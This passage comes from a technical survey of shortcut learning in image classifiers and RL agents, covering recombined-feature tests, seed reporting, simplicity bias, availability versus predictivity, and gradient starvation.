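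| Accuracy on trained combinations is near 100%, but no named cue explains it | The network uses an unlisted cue | The network combines the named cues | Check whether answers vary among images of the same combination |

A cue can be unreadable even in carefully made images. Kim and colleagues give the example of a keyboard's outline filled with elephant skin, in which the keyboard is impossible to recognise. We can't tell from such an image which cue a model prefers. In a 64-pixel drawing, a small circle and a small hexagon may be just as hard to tell apart.

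A **near miss** is an answer that gets exactly one factor wrong. Suppose the network has one output for colour and one for shape, and trains on six of the nine combinations, as in the checklist above. If it sees a red triangle, which was withheld, the possible near misses are red square, red circle, blue triangle and green triangle. All four were in training, so the fact that every near miss is a trained combination is not evidence of anything. In the four-by-four grid with two partners per value, four of the six possible near misses are trained combinations, so an experimenter would need to find that clearly more than 67% of near misses were trained combinations. For an ordered factor such as size, answers may also drift towards the middle of the training range.

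Retraining gives a better test of similarity. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, consider a task where colour decides the label: green is "dax" and purple is "fep". A network trains on green and purple diamonds, then has to classify a green circle. Whether it uses colour alone or overall similarity, it should answer "dax", because only the green diamonds share a feature with the circle. The network is then retrained with purple circles added to the training set. A pure colour rule still gives "dax", but the green circle now shares its shape with a "fep", so similarity no longer favours either label. The fall in accuracy measures how much the network relies on similarity.

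In photographs of faces, one of their networks classified the gender of blond men correctly 75% of the time when its training set contained no blond people, but only 60% when the set also contained blond women. Adding blond women also introduced a correlation between hair colour and gender, which might explain the drop without any appeal to similarity. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that networks trained on other mixes with the same correlation did nearly as well as the one trained without blond people. Their reply is weakened by the fact that, with equal numbers of men and women, any other mix with the same correlation has to include some blond men, which is the combination under test.

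**One factor right.** Averaging colour and shape accuracy hides cases where a network gets only one of them right. A network that names every colour and 20% of the shapes has the same average as one that gets 60% of each. Using three values per factor and two partners per value, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on at least one factor in each dataset fell by only 3% to 17% on unseen combinations, while accuracy on others fell much further, by about 78% for digits. With only three values, both wrong shapes are usual partners of the colour, so it is impossible to check whether the network's errors favour those partners. A fourth value makes this check possible.

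The face experiment of Scimeca and colleagues did not settle whether the networks used an unlabelled cue or a majority vote among the labelled ones. If a network uses a majority vote, its prediction should be the same for nearly all faces with a given age, gender and ethnicity. If it uses something else, such as lighting, its predictions will vary within that group, and sorting the images by prediction may reveal what differs. With generated shapes, the experimenter can also vary position, rotation and shade one at a time while keeping the combination of labelled cues fixed.

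The same within-cell check usually shows whether scattered answers come from guessing. A network can score 33% by answering 1 to every image, by guessing, or by assigning a fixed label to each new combination. Only a guessing network gives different answers to images of the same combination.

### Choosing which network to test

Training produces many candidate models, because the experimenter saves copies along the way and tries several learning rates. Experimenters usually keep the model with the best accuracy on a validation set, a group of held-out images that resemble the training images. When colour and shape are fully correlated in that set, this method can't separate models that use colour from models that use shape, because both rules score 100%.

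Choosing which network to report by its score on the recombined test inflates the reported score. Suppose twenty networks all guess among three labels on 600 images. Each has an expected score of 33.3%, but the best of the twenty will score about 37% on average. The distortion is much larger if a few networks learned the intended rule, because the experimenter then reports an unusual network as if it were typical. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls this selection method oracle selection. It adds that the result can also be too low if the experimenter limits how often they check the test score and so tries fewer settings.

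Uselis and colleagues chose the saved copy that scored best on the test set, to give their networks the best chance of succeeding. This is reasonable when the finding is a failure, since a network that fails even with this advantage is unlikely to do better without it. A success found the same way needs to be confirmed on combinations that weren't used to choose the copy.

A third option is to choose the model using images that resemble neither the training set nor the final test. *OoD-Bench* (2021) uses such a set and states the assumption that models that do well on it will also do well on the test. A generator makes such a set easy to build. The four-by-four grid with two partners per value withholds eight combinations, so the experimenter can select on red triangles, blue stars, green squares and yellow circles, and test on red stars, blue squares, green circles and yellow triangles.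 Each half contains every colour and every shape once.

If the shortcut is sometimes wrong in training, the validation set already contains a few mismatched images, and the experimenter can choose the network with the highest accuracy in its worst cell. This is impossible at a match probability of 1, because there are no mismatched images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing by average accuracy can do much worse. It also calls worst-group selection a form of oracle selection, at least for methods that claim not to need the group labels.

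None of these methods suits a study of preference, because selecting networks that answer by shape and then reporting that they prefer shape would be circular. For such a study, it is better to fix the training length and other settings in advance and report every run.

### Reporting every seed

Suppose ten networks average 50% shape answers and 50% colour answers on conflict images. Each network might split its answers evenly, or five could always answer by shape and five always by colour, in which case no single network behaves like the average.

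This happened in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), which tests networks that judge whether two shapes are the same. It reports the median of five seeds, which stays the same however badly the two worst seeds do. In the two best configurations, most seeds did well on all three sets of unfamiliar images, but one or two did much worse on all three. The networks started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training images.

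*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), a study of small transformers, instead reports the fraction of training runs that learn the true rule, using 30 random seeds in its main settings. It tests each run on 2,048 examples that agree with the shortcut and 2,048 that contradict it. These tests are repeated every 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and a run counts as a success if it gets every contradicting example right at least once. A perfect score on that many examples is very unlikely to be luck. But a run that learned the rule and later lost it still counts, so the fraction may overstate how many networks follow the rule at the end of training.

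Five seeds are too few to rule out a behaviour that only a minority of runs learn. If 30% of runs learn the shape rule, the chance that none of five runs learns it is 17%, and with ten runs it falls to 3%. Adding test images doesn't help, because it only measures the same five networks more precisely.

A seed may also score high by chance on the particular test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a check that splits the test set in half, picks the best seeds on one half and tests whether they also beat the average on the other. For a recombined test, all images of a given combination should go in the same half. Otherwise, a network whose arbitrary label for red triangles happens to be right will score well on both halves.

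## Which feature a network uses when several predict the label equally well

When several cues predict every training label, networks tend to rely on the same one. Scimeca and colleagues trained three very different networks on their dSprites images in which colour, size, shape and orientation were fully correlated: a feed-forward network with five fully connected hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer. They trained each design from ten random seeds, then scored its predictions against each cue on images covering all the combinations.

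All three designs scored close to 100% for colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3% for each of the other cues, which is the score a network gets if it always follows colour. After colour, ResNet20 scored highest on size, then shape, then orientation, so it must have followed something other than colour on some images. Results varied little between seeds. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same.

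Because such different networks agreed, Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the preference depends only on the cues, not the architecture. That is a broad claim to base on one set of drawn shapes and one set of faces. Three other studies from the same period used different images and cues.

### The same pattern with other cues

In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) used black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels. Each image contained 27 scattered white pixels and three small symbols totalling another 27 pixels. The distribution of the scattered pixels and the set of symbols each identified the class. In the first class, the scatter was uniform and the symbols were two crosses and a plus sign. In the second, the scatter was concentrated in the centre, with one cross and two plus signs. In the third, it was concentrated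 in a corner, with three plus signs. They trained fully connected networks on 22,500 images with both cues or only one, and tested them on each kind. The table gives average accuracy over five runs for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Trained on | Tested on both cues | Tested on scatter only | Tested on symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.46% | 96.17% | 33.26% |
| Scatter only | 79.18% | 99.25% | 33.48% |
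| Symbols only | 67.93% | 38.69% | 100% |

After training on both cues, the network did no better than guessing on the symbols, although the same network could learn them perfectly when they were the only cue. It also scored below 100% on the ordinary test, where the symbol rule would have scored 100%.

The stopping rule may have contributed. Training took about 849 epochs to converge on symbols alone, 95 on scatter alone and 46 on both together. Wolnitza and Dellen ended each run when it stopped improving, so the networks trained on both cues finished long before they would have learned the symbols. The architecture also matters, because the symbols appeared at random positions. A fully connected network has to learn what a plus sign looks like in each place separately, while a convolutional network reuses the same filter everywhere. Scatter may therefore seem "less abstract" partly because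 it is easier for a fully connected network to learn.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of 4,900 images in which shape and colour, or shape and texture, predicted the label equally well. They then froze each network and trained *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers that predict a feature from the network's internal activity. The probes predicted colour more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. After AlexNet was trained on images where shape and colour both predicted the label, probes predicted colour almost perfectly, but in two of the three layers examined they predicted shape less accurately than in the untrained network.

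The same order was already present in the untrained networks. A probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less well, and texture least well. An experimenter can use this order to predict, before training, which cue a network will favour. But a probe measures what a classifier could read from the features, and Hermann and Lampinen did not count the network's own answers on conflict images for these pairs. The order also has limits. Shape was easier to read than texture here, but the ImageNet networks in Kim and colleagues' conflict tests gave texture answers far more often than shape answers.

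*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses lists of 50 numbers as inputs so that the simplicity of each feature can be defined exactly. Each number is a feature that predicts the label perfectly. Along the first, a single cut separates the two classes. Along each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts. The paper defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies the inputs as well as possible using that feature.

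To see which numbers a network used, the researchers scrambled some of them by substituting values from other examples, then measured how well the network still ranked one class above the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple number but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all 49 complex ones. The result held with 249 complex numbers and for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When they removed the simple number from the data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, in which training makes the weights on the simple number larger than those on a three-band number by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

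Shah and colleagues then made one class by stacking a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and the other by stacking a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck. Four standard convolutional networks scored 100% using only the digit, and scrambling the photographs did not affect their scores. The two cues weren't quite equal in practice, because one network, GoogLeNet, scored only 95.4% with the photographs alone.

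All this evidence comes from images or numbers designed to have features that are easy to name. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers used such partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### Why one kind of solution might be more common

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference using the space of all possible weights. Each point in this space is one setting of all the network's weights, so a network with a million weights has a space with a million dimensions. A *solution* is a point at which the network gets essentially every training image right.

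In the example of red squares, blue circles and green triangles, a network that sorts all nine colour-shape combinations by colour also gets the three training combinations right, so the colour solutions are a subset of the training solutions. The shape solutions are another subset. The two can't overlap, because a red triangle would need both label 1 and label 3. The other 727 rules that fit the training labels may have their own regions of weight space. If the colour region is much larger than the shape region, a training run that starts from random weights should be more likely to end up in it. Some training methods look for several solutions in different regions.

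Nobody can measure volume directly in so many dimensions, so Scimeca and colleagues used indirect measurements on ResNet20. They first needed networks that classified images by shape, size or orientation, which ordinary training on the correlated set rarely produces. For each cue, they trained a network on every combination of features, using that cue to set the labels. They did the same for colour to keep the comparison fair.

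They moved the weights a certain distance from each of these solutions in a random direction, retrained for 50 epochs on the correlated set, and checked which cue the network then used. They used the distance at which the cue switched to estimate the size of the *basin of attraction*, the region from which training leads back to the same cue. Networks moved far from a colour solution still ended up using colour, and networks moved far enough from the other solutions also switched to colour.

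They also joined pairs of solutions by a curve along which the training error stays near zero. Somewhere along the curve, the network must switch from one cue to the other. When the curve joined a colour solution to an orientation solution, the switch came close to the orientation end, so the network used colour along most of the curve.

The last measurement was flatness, or how slowly the training error rises as the weights move away from a solution. The error appeared to rise more slowly around solutions that rely on colour than around those that rely on orientation.

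### Complexity as the underlying reason

Why would colour solutions be more common? Scimeca and colleagues appeal to *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Earlier theory on networks with randomly drawn weights gives an approximate upper limit on the probability that such a network computes a function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Each time K(f) rises by 1/a, the limit halves. Complex functions must therefore be rare, so simple ones take up most of the space. The formula doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common, and it describes networks with random weights, so applying it to trained networks requires a further argument.

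Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20s of different widths to name each cue. They used the number of parameters in the smallest one with a training error below 1% as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general.

| Cue | Preference rank | Basin size rank | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
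| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

None of the tested networks learned orientation to that standard. The parameter counts follow the order of preference exactly, but this is only suggestive, because two unrelated rankings of four cues would match by chance one time in 24.

The count is also partly circular. A small ResNet may fail to learn shape because no setting of its weights would work, or because training didn't find a setting that would. Only the first reason is relevant to shortest programs. The experiment measures how small a ResNet can be and still learn the cue from these pixels, which is close to measuring how easily a ResNet learns it.

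The evidence from basin volume is weaker still. Shape solutions had larger basins than object-size solutions, yet the networks preferred size to shape. In the face experiment, the networks preferred gender to age, but the error surface was steeper around gender solutions than around age solutions, the opposite of what we would expect if networks favored flatter solutions.

Flatness also depends on which weights we use to compute a given function. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a, set negative results to zero, and multiply by b. With one training example whose input and target are both 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input. But the average curvature of the error, a² + b², is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second, which makes the second about fifty times "sharper".

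Large networks allow the same kind of rescaling between layers. Scimeca and colleagues measured curvature and basin size with plain distances between weights, so some of the differences they found could reflect the size of the weights each cue produced. The pattern need not be an artefact, since they trained the networks in similar ways. Before relying on it, an experimenter should scale each displacement to the size of the weights in that layer and check whether the order stays the same.

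### Recent tests of the explanation

Newer work tests the explanation more than it repeats the original experiments. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys all the training labels to someone who already has the images. The message has two parts: a description of the model, and the corrections needed where the model is wrong or unsure. For N training images, its expected length in bits is

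L(model) + N × (average bits per label, given the model).

A simple model with frequent errors gives the shorter total description when N is small, and a complex but accurate model does so once N is large enough for its fewer errors to offset its own longer description. If two cues both predict every label perfectly, the second term is near zero for both. The theory then implies that a network will use the simpler cue at any N, so more images from the same three cells will never move it from colour to shape.

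Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. Colour also predicted the label, but usually less reliably than the digit's shape, so the two features weren't fully correlated. They estimated L for each feature by training networks on data where only that feature predicted the label, and adding up the extra error the networks made before learning it. They used these estimates to predict how many images a network would need to switch from one feature to another. Across their settings, the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually where the theory predicts a sudden jump.

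This is better evidence than a ranking of four cues, because the predictions came from separate networks. But a feature counts as simple here if the network learns it from few examples, and Marty and colleagues note that the description length depends on the learner. Their result therefore supports a claim about what a given kind of network learns quickly, but doesn't show that colour is simple for every learner.

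Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) offer a different reason in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. In their analysis, networks first learn the features that account for the most variance in the data. In their coloured-digit experiment, networks learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Colour sometimes mismatched the label while the digit always matched it, so networks relying on colour still made errors that training could correct. In a fully correlated training set, a network that has learned colour makes no errors, so it could keep relying on colour permanently.

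An experimenter could test the variance account against the complexity account by using fainter colours. A rule such as "redder means label 1" is just as short when the reds and blues are nearly grey, but colour then accounts for much less of the variation in the pixels. If networks switched to shape, the abstract complexity of the rules would be a poor explanation of which feature they use. A cue's *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the pixels, and a network can rely on a more available cue even when another predicts the label more reliably.

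Architecture affects which feature a network prefers more than the agreement among three ordinary designs suggested. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks in which the design alone produced a bias towards simple functions. It then replaces the usual activation function, the operation each unit applies to its summed input, with one learned for each dataset. The resulting networks learned more complex solutions and generalised better, including in cases of shortcut learning.

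### Whether colour is simple in itself

A network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. If the image shows a pure red or pure green object on a black background, the total of the red grid minus the total of the green grid is positive for a red object and negative for a green one, whatever the object's shape or position. No similar sum of the numbers in the grids can identify a square that may appear anywhere and at any angle.

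A weighted sum of the inputs also reveals several other winning cues. The total brightness of a white shape gives a rough estimate of its size, and a sum that gives more weight to pixels near the edge helps to tell central scatter from corner scatter. Shah and colleagues used a simple feature that was a single number, but they rotated the data at random before training, so no single input coordinate contained the feature and the network had to find the right weighted sum. This suggests that the important factor is whether a weighted sum reveals the cue, and separate colour channels are one way to make that possible.

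Colour's advantage therefore depends on how the image is encoded. Suppose the generator supplied a fourth grid that was bright for squares, dim for circles and dark for triangles. The picture would show the same objects, but shape would be as easy to read as colour. In theory, changing the encoding alters Kolmogorov complexity by no more than the length of a program that translates one encoding into the other. For rules as short as "red means 1", that program could be longer than the difference in complexity between the colour rule and the shape rule.

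*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) traces a colour preference to individual colour channels. Its agents were programs that learned by trial and reward to find a yellow line in a maze from pixels alone. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) had shown that such agents, given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, generally went for the gem, as if they had learned "yellow" and not "line". In many of the mazes, though, the agents had no real choice, because shrinking the images for them had erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

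Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and every colour was a pure mix of channels, such as yellow, which is full red plus full green. The table shows which objects an agent that relied on only one channel could see on a black background.

| Choice offered | Red channel only | Green channel only |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem |
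| Green line or yellow gem | Gem | Both |
| Red line or green line | Red line | Green line |

Researchers trained 100 agents on textured backgrounds, changing only the random seed, and tested each in 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred the line when it was green. A preference for colour over shape shouldn't reverse this way, since neither line was yellow. The textures contained uneven amounts of each colour, which probably made some colour channels more useful than others. When 100 new agents were trained on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

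If the channel explanation is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one are using the green channel. They should also choose the yellow gem over a red line, because they can't detect the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this relationship, and it accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. The rest needs another explanation. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel and consistently chose the line must have responded to shape or to a correlated feature, such as area.

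One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results goes against the account. They trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information. A yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in that channel, so if the agents had learned the line's shape, they should all have chosen the yellow line over the red gem. Instead, about half went for the line and half for the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

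### How much of a preference is chance

In the maze with black backgrounds, agents trained the same way split roughly evenly between preferring the red line and preferring the green line, though many had no strong preference. The seed changed both their starting weights and the mazes they trained on, so we can't tell which mattered. The agents seem to rely systematically on the brightness of a channel, but which channel they rely on appears to be largely chance.

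The same kind of luck could go unnoticed in the dSprites results. Scimeca and colleagues drew their shapes in white, red, green and blue. If a training set contains only white, red and green, one network might recognise white by its blue channel and another by its total brightness. Both would score 100% for colour on every recombined image, because the two rules agree on all three colours. They would disagree on a blue object, which has a full blue channel but only a third of white's total brightness. Similar colour scores across seeds therefore show that networks reliably use colour, but not that they use it in the same way.

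Rare behaviour is easy to miss with only a few training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while moving through the maze competently. If one run in 512 behaves like this, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including one. The researchers searched many measurements for oddities, so they were likely to find some, but this agent's preference held across 1,000 test mazes and is unlikely to be noise.

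### What a colour-driven failure supports

Suppose a network trained on red squares, blue circles and green triangles answers by colour for all six of the other shape-colour combinations. The experimenter can conclude that this network used colour when trained on this set, with these colours encoded as red, green and blue channels. If most random seeds give the same result, the conclusion also applies to the training procedure on that set. Extending it to other encodings or palettes requires more runs. Two easy checks are to repeat the experiment with colours of equal total brightness, and again with much fainter ones.

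A network that fails this way may still be able to learn shape. Scimeca and colleagues got ResNet20s to classify by shape just by training them on all the combinations with shape labels, and Wolnitza and Dellen's networks learned the symbols perfectly once the scatter was gone. In a new experiment, the reference network trained on every combination provides the same check.

It also does not show that the trained network lacks information about shape. Jiang and colleagues point out that shape may remain in a network's intermediate layers even when texture decides the answer. But that information is not necessarily intact. Hermann and Lampinen found that training on colour and shape together could leave shape harder to decode than it was in a network with random weights.

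## Why a less reliable feature can win over a more reliable one

Networks often keep relying on a less reliable cue, such as colour, even when they could lower their training error by switching to a more reliable one, such as shape.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains why a less reliable feature can win by separating a feature's availability (how easily a network can extract it) from its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data). A large coloured patch that matches the label 85% of the time may be more available than a small one that matches it 90% of the time.

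Predictivity is easy to calculate, but availability is much harder to define uniquely in mathematics, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes when applying both ideas to a different kind of problem. Calling a cue available just because a network used it would also be circular. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance a few changes to the input that should make a cue more available, then checking whether networks rely on it more.

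### Two hidden features with separate controls

Their generator first picks a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability. It then draws two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended cue (which the paper calls the core feature):

z_s = y μ_s + noise, and z_c = y μ_c + noise.

Each noise term has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two terms have a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments. The sign of each number is its guess at the label. The predictivity ρ is how often that guess is right, so the experimenter can choose ρ and solve for the mean:

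μ = √2 × erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

The generator then multiplies each number by an *amplification* α and places it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The network's input is the sum of the two resulting vectors. Amplification adds no information, because dividing by α reverses it. The generator can also pass a feature through several random nonlinear layers, which the paper calls *nesting*, so that a network has to undo more steps to recover the feature.

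### Measuring reliance against the best possible classifier

Even the best possible classifier may use the shortcut here, because the intended cue is wrong 10% of the time. For these distributions, the best classifier is a weighted sum of the two cues, with weights proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c on the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s on the intended cue. The table gives the values for an intended cue with a predictivity of 0.9.

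| Shortcut predictivity | Mean | Best weight on the shortcut, relative to the intended cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | −0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.46 |

The weight on the shortcut turns negative when the shortcut's predictivity falls below about 0.78. The two features share some of their noise, so a weak shortcut is more useful for estimating and subtracting that noise than as evidence about the label.

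To measure what a trained network does, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 inputs that cover a grid of values for the two features. If the network's answers ŷ are −1 or +1, its reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|) / n,

where n is the number of inputs. (The paper prints 2/n, which fits its stated range of −1 to +1 only if the answers are coded 0 and 1.) A network that uses only the shortcut scores +1, and one that uses only the intended cue scores −1. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier.

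With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and might look neutral, but subtracting the best classifier's reliance gives a bias of about 0.67.

A network with a positive bias can still use the intended cue more than the shortcut. In this example, a network with a bias of 0.5 does so, because its reliance is −0.17. A network that used only the shortcut would have a bias of 1.67, outside the paper's stated range of −1 to +1. Showing that the less reliable feature won therefore requires reporting the reliance as well as the bias.

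### What happens when availability rises

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could prefer a shortcut that was less predictive than the intended cue. Hermann and colleagues averaged ten runs per setting and found the same pattern with noise correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. Their default network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output their summed input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained it on 3,200 examples with squared error, the squared difference between output and label.

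Other experiments varied the network or the type of availability. Tanh units squash their input to between −1 and 1, and linear units pass it on unchanged.

| What varied | Amplification, shortcut to intended | Shortcut predictivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and width of a ReLU network | 64 | 0.85 | Bias grew with depth |
| Type of unit, in a network of depth 2 | 32 | 0.9 | Bias was larger with ReLU and Tanh than with linear units |
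| Type of unit, with one hidden layer | Several | Several | Linear networks were relatively unbiased; ReLU and Tanh networks were biased |
| Nesting of the intended cue | 1 | Several | Networks preferred the less deeply nested shortcut |

It makes sense that the linear networks were nearly unbiased. With squared error and this much data, only one weighted sum of the two features is best. If a feature is made 64 times larger, its best weight becomes 64 times smaller, so the classifier's answers stay the same. Gradient descent still learns the amplified feature much sooner, so a linear network that stopped training early would also rely on it too much.

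Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random, non-overlapping positions in images of 224 by 224 pixels. The colour of the circle encoded the shortcut and that of the square encoded the intended cue. They made the shortcut more available by enlarging the circle, which covered between 400 and 2,000 pixels, or one to five times the area of the square. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, from random weights.

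When the two colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle's colour increased with the circle's area. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when that colour was less predictive. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because both cues are colours. A preference for circles could contribute, since the circle was always the shortcut, but it wouldn't explain why the bias grew with area. Swapping the roles of the two shapes would show whether such a preference contributes.

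### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also try to prove that nonlinear units cause the bias. They use the *neural tangent kernel*, a description of how very wide networks learn. Each weight in such a network moves so little during training that the output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights. We can then predict the course of training from the kernel, a function that gives, for every pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other.

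A kernel has *eigenfunctions*, which are patterns of output across all inputs that training changes independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. With squared error, the share of the error left in a pattern after time t is

e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's. By the time the error in the faster pattern has fallen to 1%, the slower pattern still has 63% of its error.

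The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks. It assumes that the examples in each class vary so little that the class can be replaced by its centre, and it approximates part of the ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve. Under these assumptions, the kernel of a linear network has one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and the ReLU kernel has two.

Hermann and colleagues then calculate how the learned function changes if one feature becomes slightly larger or smaller. In a linear network, the single pattern can change in size but not in form, so the network is equally insensitive to both features. In a ReLU network, the mixture of the two patterns changes. The difference between the network's sensitivity to the shortcut and its sensitivity to the intended cue has the same sign as

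α_s² μ_s² − α_c² μ_c².

The shortcut therefore has more influence than the intended cue when α_s/α_c is larger than μ_c/μ_s. If the intended cue has a predictivity of 0.9, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only 1.24 times the cue's amplification to match its influence, and one with a predictivity of 0.6 needs about 5.1 times. This fits the finding that availability can outweigh predictivity.

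The proof supports the experiments less than it seems to. The first difference between the two features appears in the ninth derivative of a score that measures how closely the original and rescaled functions agree. According to the paper's formulas, a 10% change in the size of either feature changes that score by less than one part in a trillion. The proof gives the direction of the effect but doesn't explain why the measured biases were large.

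"Unbiased" also has a narrower meaning in the proof than in the experiments. Hermann and colleagues derive a linear function that weights the two hidden features in the ratio α_s²μ_s to α_c²μ_c. If the features are equally predictive and the shortcut has twice the amplification, the shortcut gets four times the weight, so the network would follow it whenever the two conflict. This network is still unbiased under the theorem, because rescaling a feature doesn't change the form of the network's function. The linear networks in the experiments came close to the best classifier for a different reason. The examples within each class varied enough for training with squared error to find the right weights.

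### Gradient starvation

A cue that a network learns quickly may prevent it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of the effect for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

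With labels of −1 and +1, let the *margin* m be the label times the network's output, so that m is positive when the answer is right. The cross-entropy loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength of its error signal is

1 / (1 + e^m).

The signal is 0.5 when the margin is 0, about 0.018 when it is 4, and about 0.00005 when it is 10. In a linear classifier, the update to each weight is the signal times the label times the feature's value, summed over all images. If colour alone has raised every margin to 4, the update for shape is only about 1/28 of what it was at the start, even though the network has learned little about shape.

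Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and sees two features that are always right, one four times as large as the other. Each weight's update is the same error signal multiplied by the feature's size, so the weights grow in the ratio 4 to 1. A feature contributes its weight times its size to the margin, so the contributions grow in the ratio 16 to 1. When training slows almost to a halt, the larger feature supplies 94% of every margin. Squared error produces the same ratio in this fully correlated case, because its error signal also disappears once the outputs match the labels.

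Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation more generally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They rewrite training as equations for each example's error signal, where the signals affect one another through features the examples share. They solve these equations for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength and show that the stronger one starves the weaker. They treat the network as linear in its weights, as in the kernel argument. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability.

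Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated this effect by training a two-layer ReLU network on points in a plane. At first, only a curved boundary could separate the two classes, and the network learned one. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a small margin, the network ignored the vertical direction almost entirely. It still did not learn a curved boundary with longer training, dropout (switching off random units during training) or a different optimiser.

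They also trained networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which removes the coupling in their equations, raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on images where colour usually indicated the wrong label. Networks trained with the penalty had still learned colour, since they scored 9.4% on images with colour but no digit, the same as the ordinary networks. But their predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it.

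Colour was the more reliable cue in this experiment, so the result doesn't show why a less reliable cue wins. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could match the label at most 75% of the time, while colour matched it 80% or 90% of the time in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned their settings on the test images, which they acknowledge is not generally valid.

### The margin argument

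*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the intended cue is always right. Each input contains 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and is multiplied by 10. The second is the intended cue, which is the label itself. The other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier could put all its weight on the second number and never make a mistake.

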